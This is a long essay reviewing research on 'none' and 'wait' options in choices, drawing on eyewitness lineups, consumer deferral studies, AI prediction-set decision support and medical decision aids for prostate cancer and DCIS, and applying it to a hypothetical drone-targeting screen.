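Nancy Steblay's 1997 meta-analysis of lineup experiments estimated that warning witnesses the culprit might not be present reduced mistaken picks by about 42% when he was absent and correct identifications by only about 2% when he was present. On those figures, a "none" option would lose very few correct identifications.

Steven Clark disputed this in *A Re-examination of the Effects of Biased Lineup Instructions in Eyewitness Identification* (2005). If a warning makes people more cautious about picking anyone, he argued, it ought to cost some correct identifications too. Having gone back through the studies, he concluded that witnesses who feel pressed to choose do identify more culprits, and do so considerably more often than guessing would allow. Wells, Steblay and Jennifer Dysart replied in 2012 that such extra identifications owe much to suggestion and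 luck, and that a court shouldn't treat them as evidence of memory. (A guess in a lineup of six finds the culprit one time in six.)

Clark is probably right that there is some loss, because a warning would discourage witnesses whose memories are weak but accurate. How much this matters depends on how often the culprit is in the lineup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warning cuts mistaken picks from 60% to 35% when the culprit is absent, and correct picks from 60% to 50% when he is present. If he is in half of 200 lineups, police get 25 fewer mistaken picks and 10 fewer correct ones. If he is in 180 of them, they get 5 fewer mistaken picks and 18 fewer correct ones. A "none" option would likewise prevent the most errors on lists that often contain no proper target, but armed forces don't publish how often that happens.

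The consequences of a wrong choice and of waiting also differ. Most mistaken picks in a lineup fall on fillers, whom the police know to be innocent and won't charge. Nobody has cleared the lorry driver in this way, and an aircraft can attack any vehicle on the officer's screen. But the officer may have another chance at the pickup an hour later, whereas a witness who has seen one lineup is less useful in a second.

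### Two good offers and no decision

The choices in shopping studies have no correct answer, so these studies can show when people defer but not whether they should. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir ran the most influential ones in 1992. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes one in which students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players. One group could buy a popular Sony for $99 or wait to learn more about the various models. A second group could also buy a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169. A third group could choose the Sony, an inferior Aiwa at its full price of $105, or waiting.

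| Choice | Sony only | Sony and better Aiwa | Sony and inferior Aiwa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the Sony | 66% | 27% | 73% |
| Buy the Aiwa | not offered | 27% | 3% |
| Wait | 34% | 46% | 24% |

Adding a second good offer made more people choose to wait. This contradicts the standard theory of choice, in which a shopper who prefers the Sony to waiting should still prefer it to waiting when the Aiwa is added. Shafir and colleagues think that people want a reason they can give for their choice. The Sony is a bargain on its own and clearly the better buy next to an inferior Aiwa, but when the Aiwa is also good, neither is clearly better.

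Seeing two bargains might also have led shoppers to expect more elsewhere, which would be a sensible reason to wait. Tversky and Shafir therefore ran a version with real goods and no option to wait. They offered 80 students $1.50, which some could swap for a metal pen and others for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic ones. When offered one prize, 75% gave up the money, compared with only 47% when offered a choice of two.

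Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, found a similar pattern with 190 students and four products. For example, 58% would buy an answering machine when they saw only one, 42% to 45% when they saw two equally attractive ones, and 77% when the second was clearly worse. In another study, 300 students first saw the same five models, so they learned nothing new about what else was on sale from the short list that followed. Across four products, adding a second attractive model still raised the share choosing nothing by 12 percentage points, and adding an inferior one lowered it by 19.

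Dhar also had 30 students think aloud. Those who put off choosing between two equal products made about as many favourable remarks about one as about the other (2.6 and 2.4 on average), while those who chose made 2.6 about their choice and 1.4 about the alternative. He concluded that people defer when options are nearly tied in overall appeal. The number of features on which the products differed had little effect.

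If officers behaved like these students, the choice of vehicles shown to an officer might change her decision even if nothing changed at the warehouse. She might press "none" when shown two equally suspicious vehicles, although she would have struck either of them alone. Adding a third vehicle that was plainly a poor target might have the opposite effect, by making the best of the three look like an easy decision.

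But *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) reports 40 replications of these and similar effects, with 26,703 participants, and the results cast doubt on whether the original findings can be repeated. Simonson had co-written the 1993 review and supervised Dhar's doctorate, so the doubt comes partly from someone close to the original work. The percentages for CD players and answering machines are a poor basis for predicting what officers would do.

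### Doctors who prescribed neither drug

In 1995, Donald Redelmeier and Shafir tested whether professionals make the same mistake. They mailed descriptions of patients to family doctors in Ontario, 287 of whom replied. One patient had osteoarthritis of the hip, and the doctor was about to refer him to a specialist who would consider surgery. Some doctors read that the patient had one drug left to try, and others that he had two. The doctors with two drugs to choose from were 19 percentage points less likely to prescribe either.

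Referring the patient without a new drug may have been reasonable. But a doctor who thought the first drug worth trying had no medical reason to abandon it because a second existed. Redelmeier and Shafir's explanation is that some doctors found it hard to choose between the two drugs and fell back on the status quo, prescribing neither.

They also asked specialists which of two patients should have surgery on a neck artery first. Adding a third patient who resembled one of the two made more specialists choose the other, who now stood out. On a screen with three similar pickups and one "none" line, "none" would stand out in the same way.

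The doctors' survey used written cases with nothing at stake, and its drug question has the same structure as the CD-player question, whose result later replications undermined. The survey is still the best evidence here of professionals deferring for a bad reason, because the correct comparison between the first drug and no drug is the same in both versions.

People may also wait for information they don't need. Tversky and Shafir asked 66 students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii before learning the result. 32% bought it, and 61% preferred to pay $5 to hold the price until the result was out. In other groups, who imagined already knowing the result, 54% of those told they had passed and 57% of those told they had failed bought the holiday straight away.

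Those figures alone don't show that waiting was pointless, since some students might go only to celebrate and others only to console themselves. So the researchers gave another group both versions, and about two thirds made the same choice in each. The result mattered to roughly a third, about half the share who had paid to wait for it. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the holiday study in 2021 and found the effect again, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the CD player finding.

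An officer could use "decide later" in the same way. Suppose she would strike the pickup whether or not the men had finished loading crates. Ten more minutes of video would then change only how she felt about the decision, and a family might walk into the yard in that time. Waiting is useful if she can name something she might see, such as children in the cab, that would stop her from striking.

### Which strikes would a "none" option remove?

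In 2003 Dhar and Simonson published experiments in which some participants had to pick one of several products, while others could also pick none. They argued that the "none" option mainly draws buyers away from middling products, such as a compromise between a cheap model and an expensive one, which people choose when they have to choose something. If the same holds for targeting, forcing a choice would inflate the number of strikes on targets that are neither very convincing nor very risky, and adding "none" would mainly reduce those strikes, not necessarily the most doubtful ones.

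In a later commentary, Evangelidis reports nine large, preregistered replications that supported only some of the original claims. The option to choose nothing did not systematically draw people away from any particular kind of product. So there is no good evidence that "none" would remove the weakest strikes first, and it might remove strong ones just as often.

The option to choose none may also affect people who never use it. Parker and Schrift (2011) argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that its presence can change which product people pick. Someone who must choose only has to decide which product is best, but someone who can refuse must also decide whether any of them is good enough. Wells saw the same difference in lineups, where witnesses may compare the faces with each other or compare each face with their memory. For the officer, the pickup may easily be the best of three targets and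 still not be worth bombing.

It may also matter when people are asked whether to act at all. Dhar and Nowlis (2004), in *To buy or not to buy*, point out that researchers usually put "none" at the end of the product list, where people focus on which product to choose, while many real shoppers first decide whether to buy anything. They propose that people evaluate products differently in the two cases. By analogy, officers might decide differently if "is a strike justified tonight?" had its own screen than if "none" were listed under three vehicles, though nobody seems to have tried this with them.

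### Deadlines and consequences

The officer has perhaps ninety seconds, while most of these participants could take their time. Across five studies in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* (1999), Dhar and Nowlis found that a time limit made people less likely to defer when the products were hard to choose between. People in a hurry tend to simplify, for instance by choosing the product that is best on one feature. If that holds in an operations centre, officers would use "none" less just when the vehicles are hardest to tell apart.

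A shopping study can't settle whether that would be good or bad. Lineup studies have a right answer but rarely set a deadline. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft had a right answer and a deadline, but they couldn't decline to answer. Separating useful caution from avoidance under time pressure would take an experiment with a right answer, a deadline and a "none" option that only some participants can use, and there doesn't seem to be one.

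Suppose 100 cadets must answer a question, and 70 are right and 30 wrong. Another 100 may decline to answer, and 60 are right, 12 are wrong and 28 decline. The option to decline has then prevented 18 errors but also lost 10 correct answers. If instead 45 are right, 27 are wrong and 28 decline, it has prevented only 3 errors and lost 25 correct answers, so most of those who declined could have answered correctly.

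In *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015), Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans report seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect disappeared when one option was clearly better. A strike is a very important decision, so this suggests that officers would choose "none" too often if it were offered.

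However, nobody held the participants in those experiments accountable for their choices. Malpass and Devine (1980) made the same criticism of lineup research, whose witnesses know that neither they nor the "offender" will face consequences. An officer can face an investigation for killing a family, and her superiors can blame her if a rocket crew she let go kills someone. Which of these she fears more will probably depend on how her commander has treated earlier cases, and experiments with students don't measure that.

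People who have to answer for a decision don't necessarily judge the options better. Shafir and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Simonson in which a clearly inferior option had more influence on people who expected to justify their choice to others, apparently because it gave them an argument for their choice. An officer who expects an inquiry may similarly look for whatever is easiest to defend, which will be the software's top recommendation in some units and "none" in others.

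There is less evidence from people making real decisions. In a 2020 review of several thousand actual police lineups, Wells and colleagues found that witnesses picked a filler, someone known to be innocent, nearly a quarter of the time, so serious consequences don't stop people from making this mistake. Those witnesses were not legally responsible for the outcome, as the officer would be. Neil Shortland, Laurence Alison and Joseph Moran, in *Conflict* (2019), collected soldiers' accounts of choices in which every option was bad, and described a kind of paralysis in which people keep weighing the options until the chance to act has gone. The accounts are memories, with no comparison group, and they can't show how often soldiers were right to hesitate.

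## Can a shorter list of options improve decisions?

Soldiers who freeze over several bad options might do better with fewer. If an officer has ninety seconds to review forty detected vehicles, most of no military interest, software that reliably removes those lets her spend the time on the few that matter. The best evidence for shorter lists comes from experiments by a group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. People did better when software removed some options and they could choose only from the rest.

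### Choosing from a set

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes software that gives a prediction set, a short list of possible answers from which the person must choose. Users often have to work out when to trust software that gives a single answer, and the prediction set is meant to avoid this problem.

The software builds the list using a method called conformal prediction. Its designers run a classifier, a program that gives each possible label a probability, on pictures whose correct label they know. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least 10% in 95 of 100 such pictures, the designers set the cut-off at 10%. For each new picture, the software then lists every label with a probability of at least 10%. If the new pictures resemble the old ones, about 95% of the lists will contain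 the correct label. A lower cut-off produces longer lists that omit the correct label less often.

In the experiment, 2,751 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chairs, clocks and bottles. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the classifier alone about 85%. Some participants had to pick from the list, while others could also choose "Other" and name a category that wasn't on it. Those who had to pick from the list were consistently more accurate. Shorter lists also helped, if they contained the right answer and the picture wasn't too easy.

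"Other" is a more useful escape than "none of these for now" because it lets people name what they want, but it still lowered accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), a later paper from the same group, gives a reason. People who could leave the list found the right answer when the list omitted it less often than they got it wrong when the list included it. But the second count, as the paper words it, includes people who picked a wrong answer from the list, so it doesn't show how much "Other" lowered accuracy.

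The software leaves "chair" off these lists when the classifier rates it as unlikely in that particular picture, whereas a strike-only list leaves out waiting whatever the drone shows. When waiting is the right answer, a strike-only list never contains it, and no choice of cut-off changes that.

### The wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to actions. At each step, an AI agent scores every possible action, and the software rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The person must choose from the actions that score within a set margin of the best. If the top three actions score 1, 0.94 and 0.7 and the margin is 0.1, the person sees only the first two.

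A margin of 0 leaves a single action, so the agent in effect decides. A margin of 1 leaves them all, so the person decides alone. (The software also adds a small random boost to every score except the best, so an action just outside the margin sometimes gets in. This makes average results change smoothly with the margin, which helps the designers find the best margin in fewer trials.)

In a test of the system, 1,600 people each played 10 games in which they fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. Each turn, the player puts out one burning square, and the fire may spread from the others, more easily where the trees are dense. The score is the number of squares still healthy at the end. At the best margin, players using the system earned an average reward 29.65% higher than people who could choose any burning square, and 2.31% higher than the agent. The reward counts lost squares as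 negative points, so the first figure presumably means that they lost nearly 30% less forest.

Most of that gain came from the agent, which did almost as well without a person choosing. The extra 2.31% suggests that people can improve on the agent when its best options are nearly tied. But it is small, and the researchers picked the best of about 40 margins after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the advantage. Several other margins also beat the agent, so the advantage probably isn't pure luck.

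Straitouri and colleagues say that a person using their system will on average do at least as well as the person or the agent alone. Margins of 0 and 1 reproduce the agent and the unaided person, so the best margin can't be worse than either. But finding that margin requires a reliable score. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one toy game, that their method uses the same margin in every situation, and that it needs separate actions that software can list. They don't yet know what determines how much the person adds, and they say high-stakes uses would have to account for safety and fairness.

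Doing nothing was not among the actions, and it would never have helped, because using water carries no penalty and putting out a square can only slow the fire. The game therefore can't show what happens when a list omits waiting and waiting is right. In targeting, adding waiting to the actions that an agent scores might not be enough. If designers trained the agent to maximise the number of targets destroyed, waiting would score close to 0 and a margin of 0.1 would always remove it.

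### Cases that people would have got right alone

A system can raise average accuracy and still cause mistakes that its users would not have made without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and measures it as the share of cases that a person gets right alone but would have got wrong with the system.

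Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the system, so researchers assume that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. Under this assumption, shortening the list can make a decision worse only by removing the right answer. Counterfactual harm is then the share of cases in which the person was right without the system and the right answer is missing from the list. Researchers can estimate this without deploying the system.

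Suppose officers face 1,000 cases. Waiting is right in 300, and officers working alone choose it in 60% of those. A particular strike is right in each of the other 700, and they choose it 70% of the time. A strike-only list raises their accuracy on those 700 to 90%, but it omits waiting and they have to choose from it, so they get all 300 of the other cases wrong. The second column shows what happens if waiting is right in only 100 cases.

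| Number of decisions | Waiting right in 300 cases | Waiting right in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the list | 180 + 490 = 670 | 60 + 630 = 690 |
| Right with the strike-only list | 0 + 630 = 630 | 0 + 810 = 810 |
| Right without the list, wrong because it omits waiting | 180 | 60 |

In the first column, the list makes officers worse overall, although it helps them a great deal in choosing between strikes. In the second, it adds 120 correct decisions. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would show a clear success, but it would miss the 60 cases in which an officer who would have waited orders a strike. The list has no net effect on accuracy when waiting is right in 250 cases.

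Counterfactual harm also excludes cases that officers would have gotten wrong without the list. In the first column, officers working alone fail to wait in 120 cases where they should have, and the list doesn't help with any of them. A strike-only list would therefore cause less measured harm among officers who rarely think of waiting, even though they might benefit most from seeing "wait" listed.

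The assumption behind the simple formula cannot be tested. Straitouri and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption that experiments can check, which is that people are on average at least as accurate with a shorter list that contains the right answer. This assumption gives only a range for the harm. The lower end is the same as before, and the upper end adds every case in which the person was wrong without the list and the right answer was on it. If the list always contains the right strike in the 700 cases, the first column's harm lies between 180 and 390 cases. The researchers admit that this gap is often large.

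In tests on two sets of data from people sorting distorted photographs, every system that removed any categories caused some harm by this measure, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm. A designer who wants less harm has to accept longer lists and, past a certain point, lower accuracy.

### If people can ignore the list

The 1,000-case example assumes that officers can't leave the list, but the officer in the operations centre can refuse all three strikes and telephone about the drone. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, studied people who could ignore the AI's list. Their 50 participants saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed, as a range of three consecutive numbers, how many shapes of a given kind it contained. An AI system then showed its own list of likely numbers, and participants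 saw the picture again for half a second and could change their range. Together they completed 1,000 of these interactions.

In one version of the system, participants whose first range contained the right number later dropped it in 5.1% of cases when the AI's lists included it, but in 35.3% when they left it out. In another version, participants whose first range missed the right number later found it 35.8% of the time when the AI listed it and 6.4% when it didn't.

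The 35.3% may rest on fewer than 20 cases, because that version handled roughly a third of the interactions and aimed to leave out a correct first answer no more than about 5% of the time. The AI probably also left out the right number more often on difficult pictures, where people would have been less sure of themselves anyway. Comparing versions avoids this second problem, because the researchers assigned participants at random. Participants gave up right answers more often with a version that could omit them up to 30% of the time than with the 5% version.

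If officers behaved like this, about 64 of the 180 who would have waited would give up the idea when the list omitted it, and the other 116 would still wait. Correct decisions would then rise from 670 to about 746, even with waiting right in 300 cases. In this example, a list that people can ignore is therefore much less damaging than one they must obey. But Noorani's participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while the officer sees three vehicles before she has decided anything. If the list keeps some officers from ever thinking of waiting, the share of those 180 who no longer wait could be well above 35%.

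Noorani and colleagues designed their system around two requirements, which *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also uses. The software should rarely drop a right answer that the person already has, and it should often supply one that the person lacks. Their algorithm adjusts its cut-offs after each problem to keep both kinds of failure near the rates that the user chose. It can supply only answers that its designers entered, so it could not suggest waiting if they had entered only strikes.

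### How long should the list be?

Some people defend short lists by arguing that too many options make people choose badly or not at all, which psychologists call choice overload. In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped, 30% bought a jar when the table held 6 jams, compared with 3% when it held 24.

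Later research makes the effect look much less general. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Alexander Chernev and colleagues argued in 2015 that overload appears under some conditions, for example when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. An officer comparing three blurry vehicles under time pressure may well meet those conditions. But most of these studies measured purchases and satisfaction, which don't show whether a decision was correct. The photograph experiment is better evidence that short lists improve accuracy.

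Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, ask how many products an AI shopping assistant should recommend. In their mathematical model, a shopper spends effort both explaining what she wants and looking through the recommendations. If explaining takes a lot of effort, she leaves many preferences unstated, and the assistant has to offer more products to cover them. When the assistant draws its suggestions directly from its beliefs about the shopper, the best number grows as e^(αd), where d is the number of features she cares about and α is usually small. For d = 15 and α = 0.15, they give a best list of 15 products, though e^(αd) is only about 9.5 for those values.

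The model describes an idealised shopper, and its numbers don't apply to targeting. It is still useful for thinking about search effort, which in the model rises with the logarithm of the list's length. Going from three lines to four would increase the effort of reading the list by about a quarter, and going from 15 to 16 by about 2%. If reading a target list works in a similar way, overload is a weak reason to leave out a single line for waiting, especially when the list is already long.

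Designers could also keep the list at three lines by replacing the third strike with "keep watching". If this lowered accuracy on the 700 strike cases from 90% to 85%, and officers chose to wait as often as they would without a list, they would make 595 + 180 = 775 correct decisions, compared with 630 with three strikes and 670 with no list. A short list may therefore keep much of its benefit without being strike-only.

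### Who decides which answer was right?

All these calculations require knowing the right answer. It is easy to check whether a photograph shows a clock or how many squares survived a fire. Noorani's algorithm even needs the true answer after each problem to adjust itself. The 1,000-case example assumes that waiting was right in 300 cases, but in practice somebody would have to determine which 300.

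Suppose the officer strikes the pickup and the explosion also kills two people in the next house. Investigators may be able to establish whether the pickup carried rockets. They can't observe what would have happened if she had waited, which also limits what software can learn from past strikes. Even people who agreed on both questions could disagree about the decision. Say everyone accepts that following the pickup until dawn had a one in three chance of leading to a larger store, and a one in ten chance of ending with rockets fired at a town. One experienced officer would follow it and another would not, because they weigh the risk to the town differently. The committee that examined the attack on the Grdelica train couldn't agree about the second bomb.

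A training exercise solves part of the problem, because the scenario's writer decides what is in the warehouse and what happens at dawn. The exercise doesn't settle how much risk to the town is acceptable. A panel of officers could vote on each case, but a five-to-four vote would be a poor basis for marking four experienced people wrong.

Evaluators might use a simpler key, such as whether the officer struck the vehicle that analysts later confirmed as hostile, but this would make waiting wrong by definition. In the 1,000-case example, suppose one strike counts as correct under this key in each of the 300 cases where waiting was actually best. The 180 officers who waited would now be marked wrong, so people working alone could score at most 610. With the strike-only list, they would score 900 if they were as accurate on these cases as on the others. The list would then appear to add at least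 290 correct decisions, although it reduced correct decisions by 40 under the first key.

Even with an agreed key, somebody would have to decide how bad each mistake is. The 2024 paper treats all mistakes as equally harmful and lists this as a limitation. In the case where waiting is right 100 times, officers alone make 40 strikes when they should have waited and 270 other mistakes, while officers with the list make 100 and 90. The list adds 120 correct decisions, but it does more harm than good if a strike that should have been a wait is more than three times as bad as each other mistake. But some of the other mistakes are strikes on the wrong vehicle, and anyone who thinks those are just as bad would have a good reason to keep the list.

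## What happens when medical decision aids list watchful waiting?

Medical researchers can find out whether waiting was right more easily than armed forces can. They can treat some patients, monitor others and compare the two groups fifteen years later, and they can ask patients how much a side effect matters to them. They have also tested what happens when a leaflet or video lists no treatment for now as an option.

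A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that describes the options in a medical decision, with their benefits and harms, and helps people work out what matters most to them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, counts making no change among the options in *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* (2024). For some illnesses the closest option to this is watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor a patient and treat only if the condition changes. Active surveillance is a more intensive form, with scheduled tests.

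### What the quality standards require

Stacey and Volk (2021) recount in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* that researchers founded the group in 2003 to agree on what a good decision aid contains. Version 4.0 of the standards has 44 criteria. An aid must meet six to count as a decision aid, ten more guard against harmful bias, and the other 28 are optional. *A Patient-Centered Website (Within Reach) to Foster Informed Decision-making* reports that its website for people considering a hand or arm transplant met all six qualifying criteria but only 12 of the 28 optional ones.

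The six compulsory criteria for decision aids include describing the available options and the good and bad features of each. *Development of a decision guide to support the elderly in decision making* also lists a bias criterion that asks for equal detail on those features, down to similar fonts. But *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* lists describing how the illness would develop "if no action is taken (when appropriate)" as an optional criterion. An aid that defines the decision as which of three operations to have could therefore compare them in equal detail and meet the compulsory criteria without mentioning what happens to people who have none of them.

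Griffith, Fichter and colleagues (2008) note in *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?* that some decision aids for bowel cancer screening help people choose a test on the assumption that they will have one.

### More than 200 trials

The 2024 Cochrane review combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants, who faced 71 decisions. People who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100 than people who had usual care, meaning general information or nothing. They were almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were probably about 75% more likely to choose an option that fitted what mattered to them, though only 21 trials measured this. They regretted their choices about as much as the usual-care group.

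Cochrane's summary gives no figures for what people chose. Henrard, a Belgian family doctor, analysed the full review in *Utiliser des outils d'aide à la décision pour les patients* (2024) and reports that fewer people using the aids chose major non-urgent surgery, fewer men chose prostate cancer screening, and more people chose bowel cancer screening. For other decisions, the aids had no effect or a variable one.

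The previous edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017) found that people with an aid were 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, with a margin of error from 25% less likely to no difference. If 50 of 100 patients would otherwise have had the operation, about 43 would have it with an aid. Men with an aid were 12% less likely to choose prostate screening. In four small trials, people with diabetes were 65% more likely to start a new drug if they had an aid. More people also chose bowel screening, so the aids don't simply make people more passive.

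The evidence that decision aids reduce surgery is weaker than it looks. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) pooled 58 trials with nearly 15,000 adults and found only a 3% reduction in surgery, which could easily be chance. The effect differed between types of surgery. AusDoc's *Prostate cancer decision aids 'make no difference'* reports a separate review of 19 trials, with more than 12,700 men, that found no effect on whether men had prostate screening. Decision aids reliably teach people about their options, but any effect on which option they choose is modest and depends on the decision.

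### Changing only the menu

None of these figures isolates the effect of listing the waiting option, because an aid also changes what people know and how long they think about the decision. Cochrane excluded trials that compared one aid with another, and testing the list of options alone would require such a trial.

Griffith and colleagues came close to such a test with two versions of a 35-minute video about bowel cancer screening that differed by less than two minutes. In the longer version, a doctor said he had chosen screening for peace of mind, and a health researcher said he had decided against it because it would only slightly reduce a small risk. The 57 people who saw both men were about as interested in screening afterwards as the 49 who saw neither (3.4 and 3.5 on a five-point scale). Those who saw both men thought the video a little less one-sided but also less clear, and rated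 it lower overall (3.5 against 3.8).

The trial was small, and the researchers assigned people by sex and by which evening they were free rather than at random. Almost three quarters of the participants were already up to date with screening. Both versions told viewers that they first had to decide whether to be screened, so both included no screening as an option. The researchers varied whether somebody spoke up for that option. A comparable trial in an operations centre would give every officer a "keep watching" button and show half of them a colleague explaining why she once pressed it.

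Before the trial, Griffith and colleagues set out the arguments for and against listing "no screening" as an option. Supporters say that listing it respects the patient's autonomy and that a two-sided account is more credible. Opponents reply that patients can always decline without being shown that option, and that listing it might put off people who would benefit from screening. Defenders of a strike-only list could make a similar argument, since the officer can always press "next". The trial gives neither side much support, because making the case for no screening made the video less clear but didn't draw people away from screening.

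Varying the number of tests on offer didn't change interest in screening either. Griffith, Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of offering different numbers of colorectal cancer screening test options*, randomly assigned people to an aid with five tests or an aid with two. That resembles adding a fourth and fifth vehicle to the officer's screen. Two older trials explicitly listed not being tested as an option, one labeling it "wait & see", and neither found a difference in screening. Both were small and compared the aid with minimal information.

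A clean test would give patients identical facts about their illness and offer surveillance to only half of them. No such test seems to exist for a serious illness, and an ethics committee would probably not let researchers hide a reasonable option from patients. A training exercise with invented vehicles would not face that obstacle.

### Prostate cancer

Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that the man dies of something else, while surgery and radiotherapy can damage urinary, sexual and bowel function. In the British ProtecT trial, which enrolled men between 1999 and 2009, researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring. A blood test for PSA, a protein that the prostate makes, had detected all of their cancers.

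*Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* describes a monitoring schedule in which men had a PSA test every three months for the first year and every six or twelve months after that, with an annual review. If a man's PSA level rose by half or more within twelve months, or if he or his doctor was worried, doctors could reassess the cancer and either continue monitoring or offer treatment.

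| After a median of 15 years | Active monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancer progressed | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The differences in deaths could easily be chance, but twice as many men on monitoring had cancer that spread. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (2026) warns against reading the similar death rates as proof that the three options are equivalent, and against applying the figures directly to men on surveillance today. More than a third of the men in ProtecT had intermediate or high-risk cancers, and doctors relied mainly on PSA tests but now also use MRI scans. Modern surveillance of low-risk cancers may well do better.

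For most men, monitoring also delayed treatment. *The Lancet Commission on prostate cancer* (2024) reports that 75% of the monitored men had further therapy within 15 years. The other quarter had none, and many of the men who were treated had years without side effects first.

Doctors had begun to offer surveillance long before these results. Laurence Klotz and colleagues in Toronto started following a group of men in 1995, planning to treat them if the cancer progressed. In the United States, Matthew Cooperberg and colleagues (2023) found that the share of men with low-risk cancer who went on surveillance rose from about 27% in 2014 to 60% in 2021. ProtecT's first results on deaths came out in 2016, so they can't have started the rise. The share ranged from 4% to 78% across urology practices. Differences between patients probably don't explain a range that wide, so a man's treatment seems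 to depend heavily on which options his urologist favours.

As far as anyone has measured, decision aids contributed much less. Philippe Violette and colleagues (2015) reviewed 14 trials of aids for men with localised prostate cancer. In the six that looked at which treatment men chose, the aids made no difference. The evidence was limited and of poor quality, and most of it dates from before surveillance was common, when a man who had read about it might still meet a surgeon who advised against it. An officer whose system has a "keep watching" button but whose commander wants strikes would be in much the same position.

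### COMET and the early breast lesions

Ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS, consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts of the breast. Many cases never become invasive cancer, but the standard treatment is surgery. In the American COMET trial, researchers randomly assigned 957 women with low-risk DCIS to surgery or to active monitoring with regular mammograms. After two years, 4.2% of the women assigned to monitoring and 5.9% of those assigned to surgery had invasive cancer in the same breast, according to *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025*, a meeting report. Monitoring met the trial's test of being no worse than surgery.

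Two years is a short time for this disease. Thorat (2025), in *COMETgazing*, points to an earlier trial in which the median time to invasive cancer was 4.9 years among women who had no further treatment after surgery. Surgery also reveals existing cancers, because pathologists examine the removed tissue. A monitored woman may have the same hidden cancer but not be counted for years, so an early comparison makes monitoring look safer than it is.

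Many women also didn't follow their assignment. The trial's main report, published in December 2024, shows that only 264 of the 473 women in the surgery group had surgery, while 82 of the 484 in the monitoring group did. This made the two groups' treatment more alike and a difference harder to detect. *Preferences of Treatment Strategies among Women with Low-Risk DCIS and Oncologists* reports that strong preferences had already made it hard to enrol women in such trials. The LORD trial, which began in the Netherlands, now lets women choose their group.

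A Japanese trial, LORETTA, gives some reason for caution. All its patients took the drug tamoxifen and had no surgery. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* (2026) reports that an estimated 9.8% had invasive cancer after five years, above the 7% limit the researchers had set. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 5.2% to 16.1%, and few of the women died.

### "Doing nothing" and a plan with triggers

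The best evidence on how to describe waiting comes from the early months of the ProtecT trial, when only 30% to 40% of eligible men agreed to have their treatment chosen at random. Researchers led by Jenny Donovan recorded the appointments and found that recruiters described surgery and radiotherapy at length, as aggressive treatments that could cure. Recruiters described the third option briefly and called it "watchful waiting", which some men took to mean that doctors would stand by and watch them die.

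The team changed the name to monitoring and had recruiters describe the regular tests and the possibility of treatment later. They also changed the order in which recruiters presented the options and the way they explained randomisation. Within a year about 70% of men agreed to be randomised, and *Improving design and conduct of randomised trials* (2002) reports that all three treatments had become acceptable. Men who agreed accepted that they might be monitored, so the agreement rate is a reasonable measure of whether monitoring had become a real option. The rate can't show how much the new name contributed, because the team made several changes together and had no comparison group.

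Zehra Omer and colleagues (2013) described DCIS to 394 healthy women using three different terms and asked each time whether they would choose surgery, medication or active surveillance. The options and outcomes stayed the same. When DCIS was called "noninvasive breast cancer", 53% chose an option without surgery, compared with 66% for "breast lesion" and 69% for "abnormal cells". The women were imagining the disease, and people who have it may respond less to the wording.

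A fuller description can also make waiting sound safer than it is. "Active surveillance" suggests that somebody will catch any change in time, but in ProtecT, cancer spread in twice as many monitored men as treated men. The trial's staff told men that the cancer might progress undetected and that they might miss the chance of a cure. For the officer, "do nothing" and "keep the drone on the warehouse until six, review every half hour, send the patrol if the pickup leaves" could describe the same decision, but she can tell what would happen next only from the longer version. An honest version would also include how often a drone loses a vehicle at night.

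### A patient and a driver

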